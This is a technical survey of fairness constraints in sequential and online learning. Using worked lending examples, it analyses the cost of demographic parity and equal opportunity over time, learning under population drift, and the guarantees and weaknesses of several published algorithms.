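In a small experiment, an agent moved around a network and collected rewards for three groups of nodes, sorted by their number of connections. Without a fairness requirement, the best policy is to go to a well-connected node and stay there. When each group was required to average a reward of at least 0.04 per step, all three reached that minimum after a few rounds. But the groups don't overlap, so the experiment doesn't test the intersections that motivate the method. It also used a simpler algorithm that converges eventually but has no useful limit on how long that takes.

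## What the constraint costs in cumulative reward

A fairness constraint costs a lender nothing if its most profitable policy already satisfies it. Otherwise, the lender has to refuse some profitable applicants or accept some unprofitable ones. Suppose applicants have one of three scores, a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 1. Groups A and B are the same size, but A has more high scores:

| Score | Chance of repayment | Average profit on a loan | Share of A | Share of B |
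|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Low | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Without a constraint, the lender accepts everyone with a high or middle score, which is 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. It earns 0.46 per applicant in A and 0.22 in B, or 0.34 overall.

Under exact demographic parity, the lender earns the most by refusing everyone in A who has a middle score. It then accepts 50 percent of each group and earns 0.31. If it instead accepted low-scoring people in B until both rates reached 80 percent, it would earn only 0.28.

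Equal opportunity lowers cumulative reward a little less. The unconstrained policy accepts 91 percent of qualified applicants in group A and 71 percent in group B. The lender can lower A's rate to match B's and still accept about one in five of A's middle-scoring applicants.

| Constraint | A accepted | B accepted | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 0.340 |
| Demographic parity | 50% | 50% | 0.310 |
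| Demographic parity, 10-point tolerance | 60% | 50% | 0.320 |
| Equal opportunity | 56% | 50% | 0.316 |
| Equal opportunity, 10-point tolerance | 68% | 50% | 0.328 |

A 10-point tolerance recovers a third of the profit lost to demographic parity and about half of the profit lost to equal opportunity. Each point of tolerance recovers the same amount here because all of A's middle-scoring applicants are equally profitable. With many score levels, the applicants just above the cut-off bring almost no profit, so closing a small gap loses very little, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the gap.

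The two criteria can differ much more on real credit scores. Hardt and colleagues used FICO data to calculate the profit of a lender that breaks even on loans with an 82 percent chance of repayment. Equal opportunity kept 92.8 percent of the maximum profit and demographic parity only 69.8 percent. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3 percent. These figures are for one round of lending, so they leave out any effect on later applicants.

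Such calculations also depend on accurate scores. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) considers an employer whose signals about one group's candidates are biased. Parity always lowers the value of the employer's hires as measured by those signals, but with ten positions to fill, it raised their true value across a wide range of bias. The paper calls this effect on true value the "long-term price of fairness", although the population doesn't change.

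### Adding up the cost as the groups change

Now suppose that B's scores improve for reasons unrelated to the lender, so that its shares become 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. The old demographic parity policy now accepts 50 percent of A and 65 percent of B, a 15-point gap in B's favour, and earns 0.37. If the lender solves the problem again, it can accept half of A's middle-scoring applicants, which brings both groups to 65 percent and earns 0.385. Without the constraint it would earn 0.40. The constraint now reduces the reward by 0.015, down from 0.03, because the unconstrained gap has also halved.

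When drift comes from outside, a lender with a constraint and a lender without one face the same applicants, so the total cost is just the sum over all steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R_t^{\text{free}} - R_t^{\text{fair}}\right)$$

If B's scores never changed, the constraint would reduce cumulative reward by 0.30 per applicant over ten steps. If the difference between the groups halved at every step, the reduction would be only 0.06, half of it in the first step. An estimate based on one month's applicants can therefore be far too high for a whole decade, or far too low if the groups move apart.

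If the drift is decision-driven, each lender's total has to come from the population that its own decisions produce.

### Why planning ahead lowers the cost

Suppose the original scores change only when a low-scoring borrower repays, which raises that borrower's score to the middle level. A lender that optimises each step separately under demographic parity accepts 50 percent of each group. It never lends to anyone with a low score, so no scores change and it earns 0.31 at every step.

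A forward-looking lender can accept 80 percent of both groups at step 1. This also satisfies parity but earns only 0.28, because the new borrowers are low-scoring people who make up 30 percent of B. Three in ten of them repay, which moves 9 percent of B to the middle level. From step 2 onwards, the lender can accept 59 percent of each group without lending to anyone with a low score, and it earns 0.328 per step. It gives up 0.03 at step 1 and gains 0.018 at each later step, so it is ahead by step 3.

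It can do better still by accepting 80 percent of both groups throughout. The low-scoring share of B then falls towards 20 percent, where parity no longer reduces the reward.

| Policy | Parity at every step | Profit at step 1 | Profit at step 10 | Total over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each step separately | Yes | 0.310 | 0.310 | 3.10 |
| Accept 80% at step 1 only | Yes | 0.280 | 0.328 | 3.23 |
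| Accept 80% at every step | Yes | 0.280 | 0.366 | 3.41 |
| Accept high and middle scores | No | 0.340 | 0.340 | 3.40 |
| Accept everyone at step 1, then high and middle scores | No | 0.200 | 0.361 | 3.45 |

The lender that plans ahead under the parity constraint earns slightly more than the unconstrained lender that doesn't plan ahead. It can't earn more than a lender following the best unconstrained plan, because the constraint only reduces the set of plans it can choose from.

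Parity also makes the investment more attractive. Each person in B who reaches the middle level lets the lender accept both that person and an additional profitable applicant from A. Without the constraint, a loan to a low-scoring applicant costs 0.4 on average and brings back 0.06 per step, so the lender would need seven more steps to recover the money, compared with two under parity.

The example favours planning because it assumes a default does no lasting damage to the borrower, but the general argument doesn't depend on that assumption. A forward-looking lender can always copy the decisions of one that optimises each step, so with a correct model of the population it never earns less in total. It is less clear how much planning adds in practice. Deng and colleagues' FICO experiment compares only forward-looking policies, so it doesn't measure the gain from planning. A lender with a wrong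 model could also pay for an investment that never produces a return.

### When the fairer policy is also more profitable

Many lenders will choose a policy from past data without planning. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study what happens to that choice afterwards. Their lender minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{loss} + \lambda\times\text{unfairness}$$

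on the current population, where the weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of fairness. Each weight gives a different policy. On the current data, none of these policies beats another on both counts. But each policy changes people's scores, and the ranking can change once the lender applies each one to the population it has produced. A higher weight may then give less unfairness with no extra loss for the lender.

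An applicant at the lender's break-even point brings no profit or loss today, so accepting people just below that point costs the lender almost nothing. If a loan leaves these people in a better state for the lender than a refusal would, the later gain outweighs the immediate loss. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under this condition, every weight below some positive level is a poor choice for both sides, provided that unfairness is measured as the burden on the worse-off group. Reducing that burden never requires the lender to accept fewer people from either group.

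Demographic parity requires more, because the lender may close the gap by refusing people in A. Its gains from B must then exceed its losses on A. In the three-score example, parity brings a future benefit at 80 percent but not at 50 percent. On FICO data, small fairness weights were poor choices when a refusal cost the lender nothing. However, the comparison covers only one change in the population and doesn't require the gap to stay within a tolerance.

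In some models, the groups converge completely and the cost of parity disappears. Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, represent each group by a bell-like or skewed distribution of repayment chances. Repaid loans raise a group's average chance, while defaults and refusals can lower it. Maximising profit separately for each group can drive the distributions apart, but a family of fair policies that includes demographic parity and equal opportunity makes them the same. If the lender misjudges the two groups' chances by different amounts, the groups almost never converge, and the constraint keeps costing the lender money.

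Convergence between groups doesn't guarantee high profits, since the groups can become equally bad risks. *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) shows that demographic parity can raise an institution's long-run reward but can also leave groups with worse qualifications.

A lender that steers towards equal groups can also escape conflicts between fairness criteria. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, model an employer whose hiring rule influences the skills that workers acquire. Once the groups are equally productive, the employer can give them both equal hiring rates and equal error rates, which is normally impossible while their productivity differs. The employer can't make the groups equally productive while treating them equally if there is only one measure of skill, but it can if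 there are many, because it can choose which skills to reward. But Somerstep and colleagues consider only the final state. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), which also selects policies by the state they lead to, found that unfairness could look different in the short term and the long term. A stepwise constraint also applies during the transition, so it may rule out the fastest route or the one that loses the least reward.

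### The price of fairness in a single step

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, define the price of fairness as the largest share of profit that a constraint can cost:

$$\text{PoF} = \max_I\left(1 - \frac{\text{Fair-OPT}(I)}{\text{OPT}(I)}\right)$$

An instance $I$ specifies the groups' scores, the chance of repayment at each score, and how a repayment or default changes the lender's profit and the borrower's score. $\text{OPT}(I)$ is the highest profit without the constraint, and $\text{Fair-OPT}(I)$ is the highest profit with it. Demographic parity reduces profit by about 9 percent in the three-score example, but the price of fairness is the worst case over all instances.

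Jabbari and Wang's constraint requires the groups' mean scores to differ by at most $\alpha$ after the loans, which is different from both demographic parity and equal opportunity. A lender could satisfy it by accepting half of B and nobody in A, or violate it while accepting both groups at equal rates. Their results therefore don't measure how much cumulative reward would be lost under either demographic parity or equal opportunity.

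A simplified version of their proof shows how the share of reward lost can approach 1. Suppose everyone in A has a score of 61 and is certain to repay, while everyone in B has a score of 60 and a 50 percent chance of repaying. A repaid loan earns the lender 1 and adds 10 points to the borrower's score, and a default costs the lender 1 and subtracts 10 points. All the expected profit comes from A, but lending to everyone in A raises its mean score to 71, while B's expected mean stays at 60 whatever the lender does. If the means may differ by at most 2 points, the lender can lend to only 10 percent of A and loses 90 percent of its profit. As the limit approaches the initial difference of 1 point, the loss approaches 100 percent.

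The published version sets the cost of a default to 1.1 instead of 1. B's expected score then rises slightly with each loan, which lets the lender accept about 5 percent of A even under the strictest limit. Setting the cost to 1 fixes the proof.

The groups in this example have similar scores, but nobody in A has the same score as anybody in B. Jabbari and Wang prove a similar result for groups whose score distributions are almost identical. It covers only policies that never lend to people whose loans would, on average, lose the lender money and lower their own scores. If 99 percent of each group has a very low score and almost no chance of repaying, and the remaining 1 percent is as before, the lender's entire profit comes from 1 percent of A. The constraint can still eliminate nearly all of that profit.

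This requires a much stricter limit, however. Lending to that 1 percent raises A's mean by only 0.1 points, so a limit of 2 points costs the lender nothing. The limit has to fall to 0.02 points before the lender loses 90 percent of its profit. Jabbari and Wang write the price as $1 - O(\alpha)$, but its hidden constant grows as the groups become more alike. Fairness between nearly identical groups can therefore cost the lender a large share of its profit only if the lender must make their means nearly identical too, and that profit is small.

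### Investment over many steps

When decisions span many steps, Jabbari and Wang apply the fairness limit only at the end and leave enforcement at every step to future work. They divide applicants by how a loan is expected to affect the lender's profit and the applicant's score. Some applicants bring a profit and gain points. Others, the investment candidates, lose the lender money at first but gain points. The lender never accepts anyone expected to lose it money and also lose points. They also assume that no applicant would make the lender a profit while their own score fell.

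In the simpler of the two investment policies, the lender accepts everyone whose score it expects to rise. Investment candidates become profitable as their scores climb to the maximum, so the initial loss happens once while the later profit continues. Suppose everyone takes 10 rounds to reach the maximum, and the lender loses 2 per person in each of those rounds and earns 1 per person in each later round. A lender without a constraint could earn at most 1 per person per round. The constraint then reduces the lender's profit by at most a fraction $30/T$, which is 30 percent over 100 rounds and 3 percent over 1,000. A patient lender would want to make the same investments without the constraint, so the constraint requires little that the lender wouldn't already do for profit.

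The proof that this also makes the groups more equal has a gap. Suppose 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B start with a score of 60 and are almost certain to repay, while everyone else has a score of 0 and never gets a loan. The mean scores are 48 and 30, which are 18 points apart. Once all borrowers reach 100, the means are 80 and 50, which are 30 points apart. But Jabbari and Wang's theorem for lending with a score update after every loan predicts that the difference will shrink. The proof includes the scores of people who never borrow but doesn't account for one group having a larger share of them. The conclusion holds when the same share of each group can borrow.

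That theorem also assumes that accepted applicants rarely default. If A's advantage is 20 points on a 100-point scale and the proof's constant is 10, at most 2 percent of them may default. A loan with a 2 percent default risk loses money only if a default costs more than 49 times what a repaid loan earns, so few real lenders would have any investment candidates left.

In a second version, the lender makes many loans to each person before updating their score, which averages out bad luck. The proof no longer needs a low default rate, but it assumes that a loan raises everyone's expected score, whatever their current score. Everyone can then reach the maximum, so the groups do converge. However, the number of loans is unrealistic. If a repayment adds 2 points and a default removes 10, the theorem for 100 rounds requires about 276 loans to each person between updates.

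Jabbari and Wang also ran simulations. In a single step, the price fell to zero at a stricter limit on synthetic scores than on FICO scores. For the long-run test, they simulated a million people over 100 steps, with mean scores of 90 in A and 70 in B, and compared four policies:

- maximising profit at each step
- investing in people whose scores should rise
- maximising profit while keeping the expected difference in means within a small limit
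- forcing that difference to zero at each step

The investment policy reduced the difference in means and earned more than the other three. This is good evidence for planning ahead, but it doesn't show that a policy can meet a fairness limit at every step with little loss of reward, since the investment policy didn't have to meet one.

Jabbari and Wang state that all their instances satisfy the assumption that no borrower brings a profit while losing points. But in the printed baseline, a repaid loan earns the lender 2 and adds 2 points to the borrower's score, while a default loses the lender 2 and removes 14 points. A borrower with a 70 percent chance of repaying therefore earns the lender 0.8 on average but loses 2.8 points. Either the printed settings contain a misprint or the baseline breaks the assumption.

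### Accurate forecasts and demographic parity

These investment calculations require a model of how people respond to loans. Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz (2021), in *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability*, study what a learner can achieve without such a model. In each round, a lender sees an applicant's score but not their group, and forecasts the chance of repayment. An adversary chooses the true chance, which can change arbitrarily between rounds. The lender then learns the group and the outcome, so selective labels aren't a problem.

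Chzhen and colleagues express every goal as a target for running averages. Their version of demographic parity, for example, requires the average forecast so far to be almost the same in both groups, but does not constrain each round separately.

They prove a simple test for whether the lender can meet several goals together. If the lender could meet all the goals on average against every fixed rule for choosing repayment chances that the adversary might announce, it can also meet them in the long run without the announcement. If some rule defeats it, the goals are incompatible. The test applies when the targets form a closed convex set and the lender can estimate the distribution of scores and groups reasonably quickly.

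Demographic parity and calibration together pass this test. Calibration means that, for instance, 70 percent of people with a forecast of 70 percent repay. The lender can satisfy both by forecasting the overall repayment rate for everyone, but these forecasts are useless for deciding who should get a loan.

The goals conflict if the forecasts must be calibrated within each group. The best trade-off depends on the total variation distance between the groups' score distributions, which is the share of one group that would need a different score to match the other. In the three-score example, the distance is 0.3. If high scorers always repaid, low scorers never did, and middle scorers repaid at the same rate in both groups, the groups' repayment rates would differ by 30 points. If the lender wants average forecasts that differ by only 10 points, its errors in the two groups must add up to at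 least 20 points.

Chzhen and colleagues prove that this is the best possible guarantee when group membership affects repayment only through the score. The conflict is much worse if membership can also affect repayment directly. The table leaves out a small rounding error.

| Allowed gap in average forecasts | Total calibration error if group matters only through the score | Total calibration error if group can matter directly |
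|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

These guarantees are for the worst case. With the repayment chances in the original example, accurate forecasts would average 69 percent in A and 51 percent in B, so the conflict would span only 18 percentage points.

The scores and groups must also come from a fixed distribution. The adversary can make people with a given score more or less likely to repay, even in response to earlier forecasts, but it can't change who applies. When B's scores improved in the earlier example, the distance between the groups fell from 0.3 to 0.15. The smaller distance would allow a better trade-off, but the guarantee doesn't cover a change in scores.

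## Relearning the policy while the population drifts

Past data helps a lender only while it describes current applicants. Deng and colleagues' method pools transition counts from every earlier episode, so after a recession it would keep computing policies for the lender's earlier applicants.

How much a lender has to relearn depends on the fairness constraint. In the earlier recession example, a fall in group B's qualification rate broke demographic parity but not equal opportunity. Asiaee and Aryan show that such a change can also disturb predictive parity, which requires the same share of accepted people to be qualified in each group. In our example, 86 percent of those accepted from B could repay before the recession, but only 73 percent could after it. The old rule may therefore lose money now, even if equal opportunity is the only constraint and still holds.

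### Forgetting old data

A lender can ignore records older than a certain age, or it can discount them, for example by reducing the weight of every record by 10 percent each month. The choice hardly matters under steady drift, because with equal numbers of applicants each month, a 10 percent discount gives the same sampling error and lag as a 19-month window. But six months after a sudden change, records from before it still make up 68 percent of the window and only 53 percent of the discounted data. After 19 months, the window contains none of these records, while they still make up 14 percent of the discounted data.

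Restarting discards everything learned so far at fixed times. The lender can then use a method designed for a stable population, because the population changes less between two restarts than over the whole horizon. But if nothing has changed, the lender has to relearn what it already knew, and if a recession begins just after a restart, the pre-recession data stays in use until the next restart.

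The best interval between restarts depends on the population's total change, and a limit on that total is called a variation budget. Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, add up the changes in rewards, constraints and transitions from each episode to the next. Such a budget limits how much the policy must relearn but not how suddenly, so a recession that cuts a repayment rate by 20 percentage points at once uses as much of the budget as 20 monthly declines of one point.

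### Learners for every interval length

A lender that doesn't know how fast its population drifts can run several learners at once, each using a different span of past data. *Adaptive Fairness-Aware Online Meta-Learning for Changing Environments* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents FairSAOML, an algorithm that combines this idea with a fairness constraint.

They begin by replacing the usual measure of regret. Suppose a boom lasts 90 months and a recession 10. The best fixed policy for all 100 months is close to the best one for the boom, so a lender that never adapts to the recession can have almost no regret. Zhao and colleagues instead compare the learner with the best fixed model on every interval of length $\tau$ and take the worst result:

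$$\max_{s}\left(\sum_{t=s}^{s+\tau-1} f_t(\theta_t) - \min_{\theta}\sum_{t=s}^{s+\tau-1} f_t(\theta)\right)$$

$\theta_t$ is the learner's model in round $t$, and $f_t$ is its prediction loss. With $\tau = 10$, one of the intervals is the recession, so the lender's failure to adapt becomes visible.

The fairness constraint limits the sum of $(|\Delta_t| - \omega)$ over every interval, where $|\Delta_t|$ is the gap in round $t$ and $\omega$ is the tolerance. Rounds with gaps below the tolerance add negative terms, so they can offset rounds above it. With a tolerance of five points, ten rounds with no gap cancel one round with a gap of 55 points.

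The method also measures the gap between groups as the difference in their average model scores, because acceptance rates are harder to optimise. This difference can be zero even when acceptance rates are far apart. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.1, while half of group B scores 0.9 and the other half scores −0.7. Both averages are 0.1, but a lender that accepts everyone with a score above zero accepts all of A and only half of B.

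FairSAOML covers time with intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds and assigns one learner to each length. When a new batch of data arrives, it does the following:

1. It tests the current model on the new batch.
2. It activates the learners whose intervals begin in that round. In round 5 of 18, these intervals are round 5 alone, rounds 5 and 6, and rounds 5 to 8.
3. Each active learner starts from the current model and adjusts it to reduce prediction loss plus a multiplier times the unfairness. Learners with shorter intervals take larger steps.
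4. The algorithm gives more weight to learners that have done better than the combined model, then updates the combined model and its multiplier from the weighted total.

After a sudden change, the learners with short intervals have little old data, so the algorithm can in principle shift weight to them. However, Blum and colleagues proved that better tracking can make error rates unequal between groups over the whole sequence.

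The 2022 paper bounds the regret on any interval by order $\sqrt{\tau \log T}$ and the summed violation by order $(\tau T \log T)^{1/4}$. The second bound gives no information about a single round. With 96 rounds, a constant of 1 and $\tau = 1$, it allows a summed violation of about 460 percentage points.

Its proof also drops a term in the last step. The term reflects how far an unfair model's loss can fall below the fair benchmark's, an amount that may grow in proportion to $\tau$. The larger this difference, the more violation the bound must allow. With the term kept, the bound on violation over the whole sequence grows like $T^{3/4}$ instead of roughly $\sqrt{T}$. For 10,000 rounds and a constant of 1, the bound is 1,000 instead of about 170.

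### Experiments with police stops and film ratings

Zhao and colleagues tested FairSAOML on records of police stops in New York, with race as the protected attribute. They split each borough's records into 32 batches of ten days and placed three boroughs end to end, which gave 96 rounds with two sudden changes. In one sequence, the racial disparity in the data rose from 0.44 in Brooklyn to 0.53 in Manhattan and 0.65 in Staten Island. In the other, it fell from 0.74 in the Bronx to 0.68 in Queens and 0.65 in Staten Island.

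The second dataset contained 100,000 film ratings from 943 people, with gender as the protected attribute. The researchers used three copies of it and reversed the sign of every unprotected feature in the middle copy. Both tests have abrupt changes, but neither resembles a recession, in which the same population changes over time.

The paper measures fairness as the ratio of positive decision rates between the groups. FairSAOML exceeded 0.8, a common rule of thumb, in the last several rounds. But a ratio of 0.8 still allows a 10-point gap, such as rates of 50 and 40 percent, and the result doesn't show that earlier rounds met even this standard. Over ten runs, FairSAOML was more accurate than most of the six other methods and adapted better after the changes.

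*Dynamic Environment Responsive Online Meta-Learning with Fairness Awareness* (Zhao, Mi and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of choosing the intervals. Starting a new learner in every round was the slowest and required 96 learners by the end of the police data. The original scheme needed only 6, but the number of rounds had to be known in advance. A third scheme needed 7 and did not have this requirement. All three have the same published bounds and passed the ratio of 0.8 only in the later rounds.

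In these experiments, the learners with long intervals gained weight over time and those with short intervals lost it. Zhao and colleagues presented this shift as helping the model adapt. Their test on film ratings suggests the opposite, because the versions with the longest intervals did slightly better on the first copy of the data but worse on the last. Each copy lasts 30 rounds, so an interval of 32 rounds always mixes old data with new.

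### Separating what changes from what stays

Most of the same researchers made this criticism a year after the first paper, in *Towards Fair Disentangled Online Learning for Changing Environments* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). They argue that FairSAOML's long-interval learners retain information from old environments. They also point out that FairSAOML assumes some batches are available in advance. For example, a learner activated in round 5 for rounds 5 to 8 covers data that hasn't arrived yet.

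Their replacement, FairDolce, tries to separate the features that predict the outcome from those that only reflect the current environment. It trains a network to split each example into these two parts, then combines the predictive part of one example with the environmental part of another. The classifier must give the same answer for the combination as for the example that supplied the predictive part. When the environment changes, the part of the network that extracts the predictive features should do most of the adjusting, while the classifier stays roughly the same.

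This works only if the relation between features and outcomes is stable, as the paper assumes. In lending, this assumption allows for a change in who applies, but not for a recession that makes people with the same features less likely to repay.

FairDolce's regret is measured against a benchmark that can change over time. The regret bound is $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$, where $P_T$ is the total distance that the benchmark's parameters move. If they move by the same amount every round, $P_T$ grows linearly with $T$, and so does the bound. The bound on fairness violations is of order $\sqrt{T}$, and rounds below the limit no longer offset rounds above it.

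That is a better measure than the sum in the 2022 paper, but the printed definition takes only the positive part of the signed gap, so it ignores gaps that favour one of the two groups. A second constraint with the sign reversed would fix this.

The experiments used the police records, Chicago crime data, the German Credit dataset of 1,000 borrowers, and images of handwritten digits. The digits were red or green, with colour as the protected attribute, and the researchers rotated them by six angles. The correlation between colour and the correct label fell from 0.9 at the first angle to 0.05 at the last. FairDolce was fairer and more accurate overall than FairSAOML, and it again passed the ratio of 0.8 in the last several rounds. The sequences, with only 18 batches of digits and 6 of German Credit, were too short to test a bound on long-run growth.

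Among later work on drifting data, *Continuous Fair SMOTE* (2025) generates extra examples of under-represented kinds of people as the data arrives, so it doesn't need to know which group is at a disadvantage, but it sets no limit on the gap between groups. *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback* (2025) lets the fairness goals change over time and includes them in the learner's reward, but it also doesn't enforce a constraint at every step.

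### Small totals with large gaps

A learner's cumulative violation can grow much more slowly than time while its worst gaps never get smaller. Suppose a lender has a tolerance of five points, and its applicant population changes suddenly on days 100, 400, 900, 1,600 and so on. Each change pushes the gap to 30 points, which is 25 over the tolerance. The lender relearns quickly, so this excess shrinks by a fifth every day, and each change adds a total of 125 points to the cumulative violation.

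| Period | Changes so far | Cumulative violation | Average excess per day | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 days | 3 | 375 points | 0.38 points | 30 points |
| First 11,000 days | 10 | 1,250 points | 0.11 points | 30 points |

The total violation grows roughly like the square root of time, which is as good as most proven bounds. But the average violation falls only because the changes become rarer, and people who apply on day 10,000 face the same 30-point gap as those who applied on day 100.

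Recent theory has improved the guarantees on total violation without removing this problem. Much of it concerns online convex optimisation, in which a learner chooses an action in each round and then sees that round's convex loss and constraint functions. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) changes its algorithm so that its guarantee covers the sum of positive violations only. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) proves bounds of about $\sqrt{t}$ on both regret and cumulative violation that hold at every time $t$, without knowing how long the process will last. Both guarantees still bound the running total, so over 10,000 days a limit of $\sqrt{t}$ would permit 400 days with an excess of 25 percentage points.

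The bound on the total is smaller when the constraint changes slowly. *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a bound of order $T^{3/4}$ for arbitrary changes and $\sqrt{T\delta} + T\delta$ when the constraint moves by at most $\delta$ per round. Over 10,000 rounds with $\delta = 0.001$, the second bound is about 13 and the first is 1,000, ignoring constants. With $\delta = 0.1$, the two are about equal.

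A regret bound's benchmark matters as much as its rate. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (2026) compares the learner with a fixed action. When a constraint changes, a fixed benchmark usually has to satisfy every version of it, which can leave few options under demographic parity. Asiaee and Aryan's result on changing qualification rates implies that the only fixed rules with exact parity throughout may be ones that can't tell qualified people from unqualified ones. Matching the profit of such a rule is a weak guarantee. A benchmark that changes with the constraint avoids this problem, and *Bandits in Flux* (2026) uses one even though its learner observes the cost and constraint only for the action it took.

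### No violation at any step

All these learners learn about a constraint only after they act. If a lender knows the current population before it acts, it can satisfy demographic parity exactly. *Fairness with Exponential Weights* (Pasteris, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) studies a learner that receives the distribution of scores in each group before every decision and must choose a policy with exact parity for that distribution. Its regret against any policy that is fair under every distribution it receives still grows only like $\sqrt{T}$.

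If the distribution is unknown, the learner can estimate it from the people it has seen so far. Parity then holds exactly in that record, but not among today's applicants. In the earlier three-score example, the share of B with a high or middle score rose from 50 to 65 percent. After nine months of the old scores and one month of the new ones, that share is 51.5 percent in the record. A lender that accepts 51.5 percent of A and everyone in B with a high or middle score has equal acceptance rates in the record but a 13.5-point gap among today's applicants.

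Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, show how to avoid violations even when the learner sees each constraint too late. They assume that the constraint changes slowly. Suppose the tolerance is five points and no policy's gap can change by more than one point a month. The lender chooses the best policy whose gap last month would have been at most four points, and this month's gap can't exceed five. In general, if $g_t(x) \le 0$ means that action $x$ satisfies the constraint and $\delta$ is the largest possible change, then

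$$g_t(x_t) \le g_{t-1}(x_t) + \delta \le 0$$

The first inequality comes from the limit on change and the second from how the lender chose $x_t$. The margin costs the lender little. In the three-score example, giving up one point of tolerance lowers profit by 0.001 per applicant, from about 0.31.

This simple version requires the lender to solve a constrained problem in every round. Hamoud and colleagues' more efficient algorithm solves one only at the start, then adjusts a weight on the constraint. It lowers the weight by a small step when the last solution was safely inside the limit, and raises it by a large step when the solution was too close to the limit. No single step size works for both, because the lender must avoid overshooting when lowering the weight and must get all the way back to safety when raising it.

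The guarantee depends on conditions that a lender may struggle to meet:

- **A known limit on change.** It must hold for every policy the lender could choose, and it must be smaller than the tolerance.
- **A safe start and some slack.** The lender needs an initial policy that satisfies the constraint, and in every round some policy must satisfy it with room to spare.
- **Full information afterwards.** The lender must learn, without error, what gap each possible policy would have produced.

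The second condition is easy to meet for demographic parity, since accepting everyone with the same probability gives a gap of zero. The first condition excludes sudden shocks. In an earlier example, a recession moved one rule's gap from 0 to 12 points, and no policy can keep a 12-point margin within a five-point tolerance. A lender that saw such a shock coming could accept people at random until it had relearned its policy. At a 50 percent acceptance rate, this would earn only 0.10 per applicant in the three-score example, compared with 0.31 under the best policy with exact parity.

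Sampling error makes the third condition hard to meet. A lender has the scores of everyone who applied, including those it refused, so it can calculate what the demographic parity gap would have been under another policy. But with 200 applicants per group, the result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take about 19,000 applicants per group every month. The lender can't make the same calculation for equal opportunity because it has no repayment outcomes for the applicants it refused (the selective labels problem).

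The efficient algorithm also requires a smooth constraint, while the simple version is safe without one. The absolute gap isn't smooth because it has a corner at zero. Squaring the gap removes the corner but increases the necessary margin. For example, if a policy's gap rises from 50 to 51 percentage points, the squared gap rises by 0.0101, about four times the square of a five-point tolerance.

For strongly convex losses, the regret bound is of order $\sqrt{(V_f+V_g)T}$, where $V_f$ is the total change in the losses and $V_g = \delta T$ is the limit on total change in the constraint. The constraint alone contributes $T\sqrt{\delta}$, so drift that is four times slower halves this contribution. If the population keeps drifting at the same rate, even slowly, the lender can stay within the tolerance forever, but its average regret per step need not shrink.

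The source of the drift doesn't matter for safety as long as each change is below $\delta$. But the regret bound compares the lender with a benchmark that faces the same sequence of applicants. That comparison is reasonable when the lender's decisions don't cause the drift, but not when different loans would have produced different applicants.

### A learner that changes its own applicants

Du (2025), in *Optimistic Feasible Search for Closed-Loop Fair Threshold Decision-Making*, studies population drift caused by the decisions themselves. A lender chooses one cut-off for all applicants in each round, and the resulting acceptance rates affect the scores of later applicants. The algorithm, OFS, tries cut-offs from a fixed grid and records the average reward and fairness gap for each. It picks the most promising cut-off among those that appear fair, or the one with the smallest apparent violation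 if none do.

Du tested OFS on one synthetic task and two based on real data. The German Credit task concerns loans, and the COMPAS task concerns predictions of whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The groups in both are men and women. The table gives averages over ten runs. For German Credit and COMPAS, the violations also include acceptance rates outside the required range of 30 to 99 percent.

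| | Synthetic | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 6 points | 2 points | 3 points |
| Cumulative violation, OFS | 8 | 31 | 27 |
| Cumulative violation, primal-dual | 33 | 179 | 161 |
| Reward, OFS | 0.307 | 0.455 | 0.756 |
| Reward, primal-dual | 0.029 | 0.393 | 0.668 |
| Reward, no constraint | 0.066 | 0.113 | 0.138 |
| Acceptance rate of the best fair cut-off | 99.6% | 98.8% | 98.5% |

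OFS clearly beat the primal-dual method, but the last row makes the result much less impressive. When a lender accepts nearly everyone, demographic parity is almost automatic. If two groups are the same size and the lender refuses 0.4 percent of all applicants, the gap can't exceed 0.8 percentage points. On the synthetic task, which has no upper limit on acceptance, a lender could get a gap of zero by accepting everyone without learning anything. The simulations based on real data also favor accepting more people, because a higher acceptance rate can bring in more high-scoring people later.

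The competitors were also weak. A learner with no constraint can use the best fair cut-off, so it should earn at least as much as OFS. Here it earned only 18 to 25 percent as much, so it failed to find a good policy. Both competitors estimate which way to move the cut-off from one noisy observation at a time. For the primal-dual method, none of the settings in Du's tuning test satisfied the constraints.

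OFS is optimistic only about reward. For fairness, it adds the margin of error to the estimated violation and accepts a cut-off only if the sum is within the limit, whereas an optimistic test would subtract the margin. Passing this test can take many trials. On German Credit, the best fair cut-off has a gap of 1.53 points, only 0.47 points below the tolerance. If the constant in the margin formula is 1 and the logarithmic term is 10, OFS must try that cut-off about 450,000 times before it passes. Until some cut-off passes, OFS mostly picks the one with the smallest apparent violation and ignores reward.

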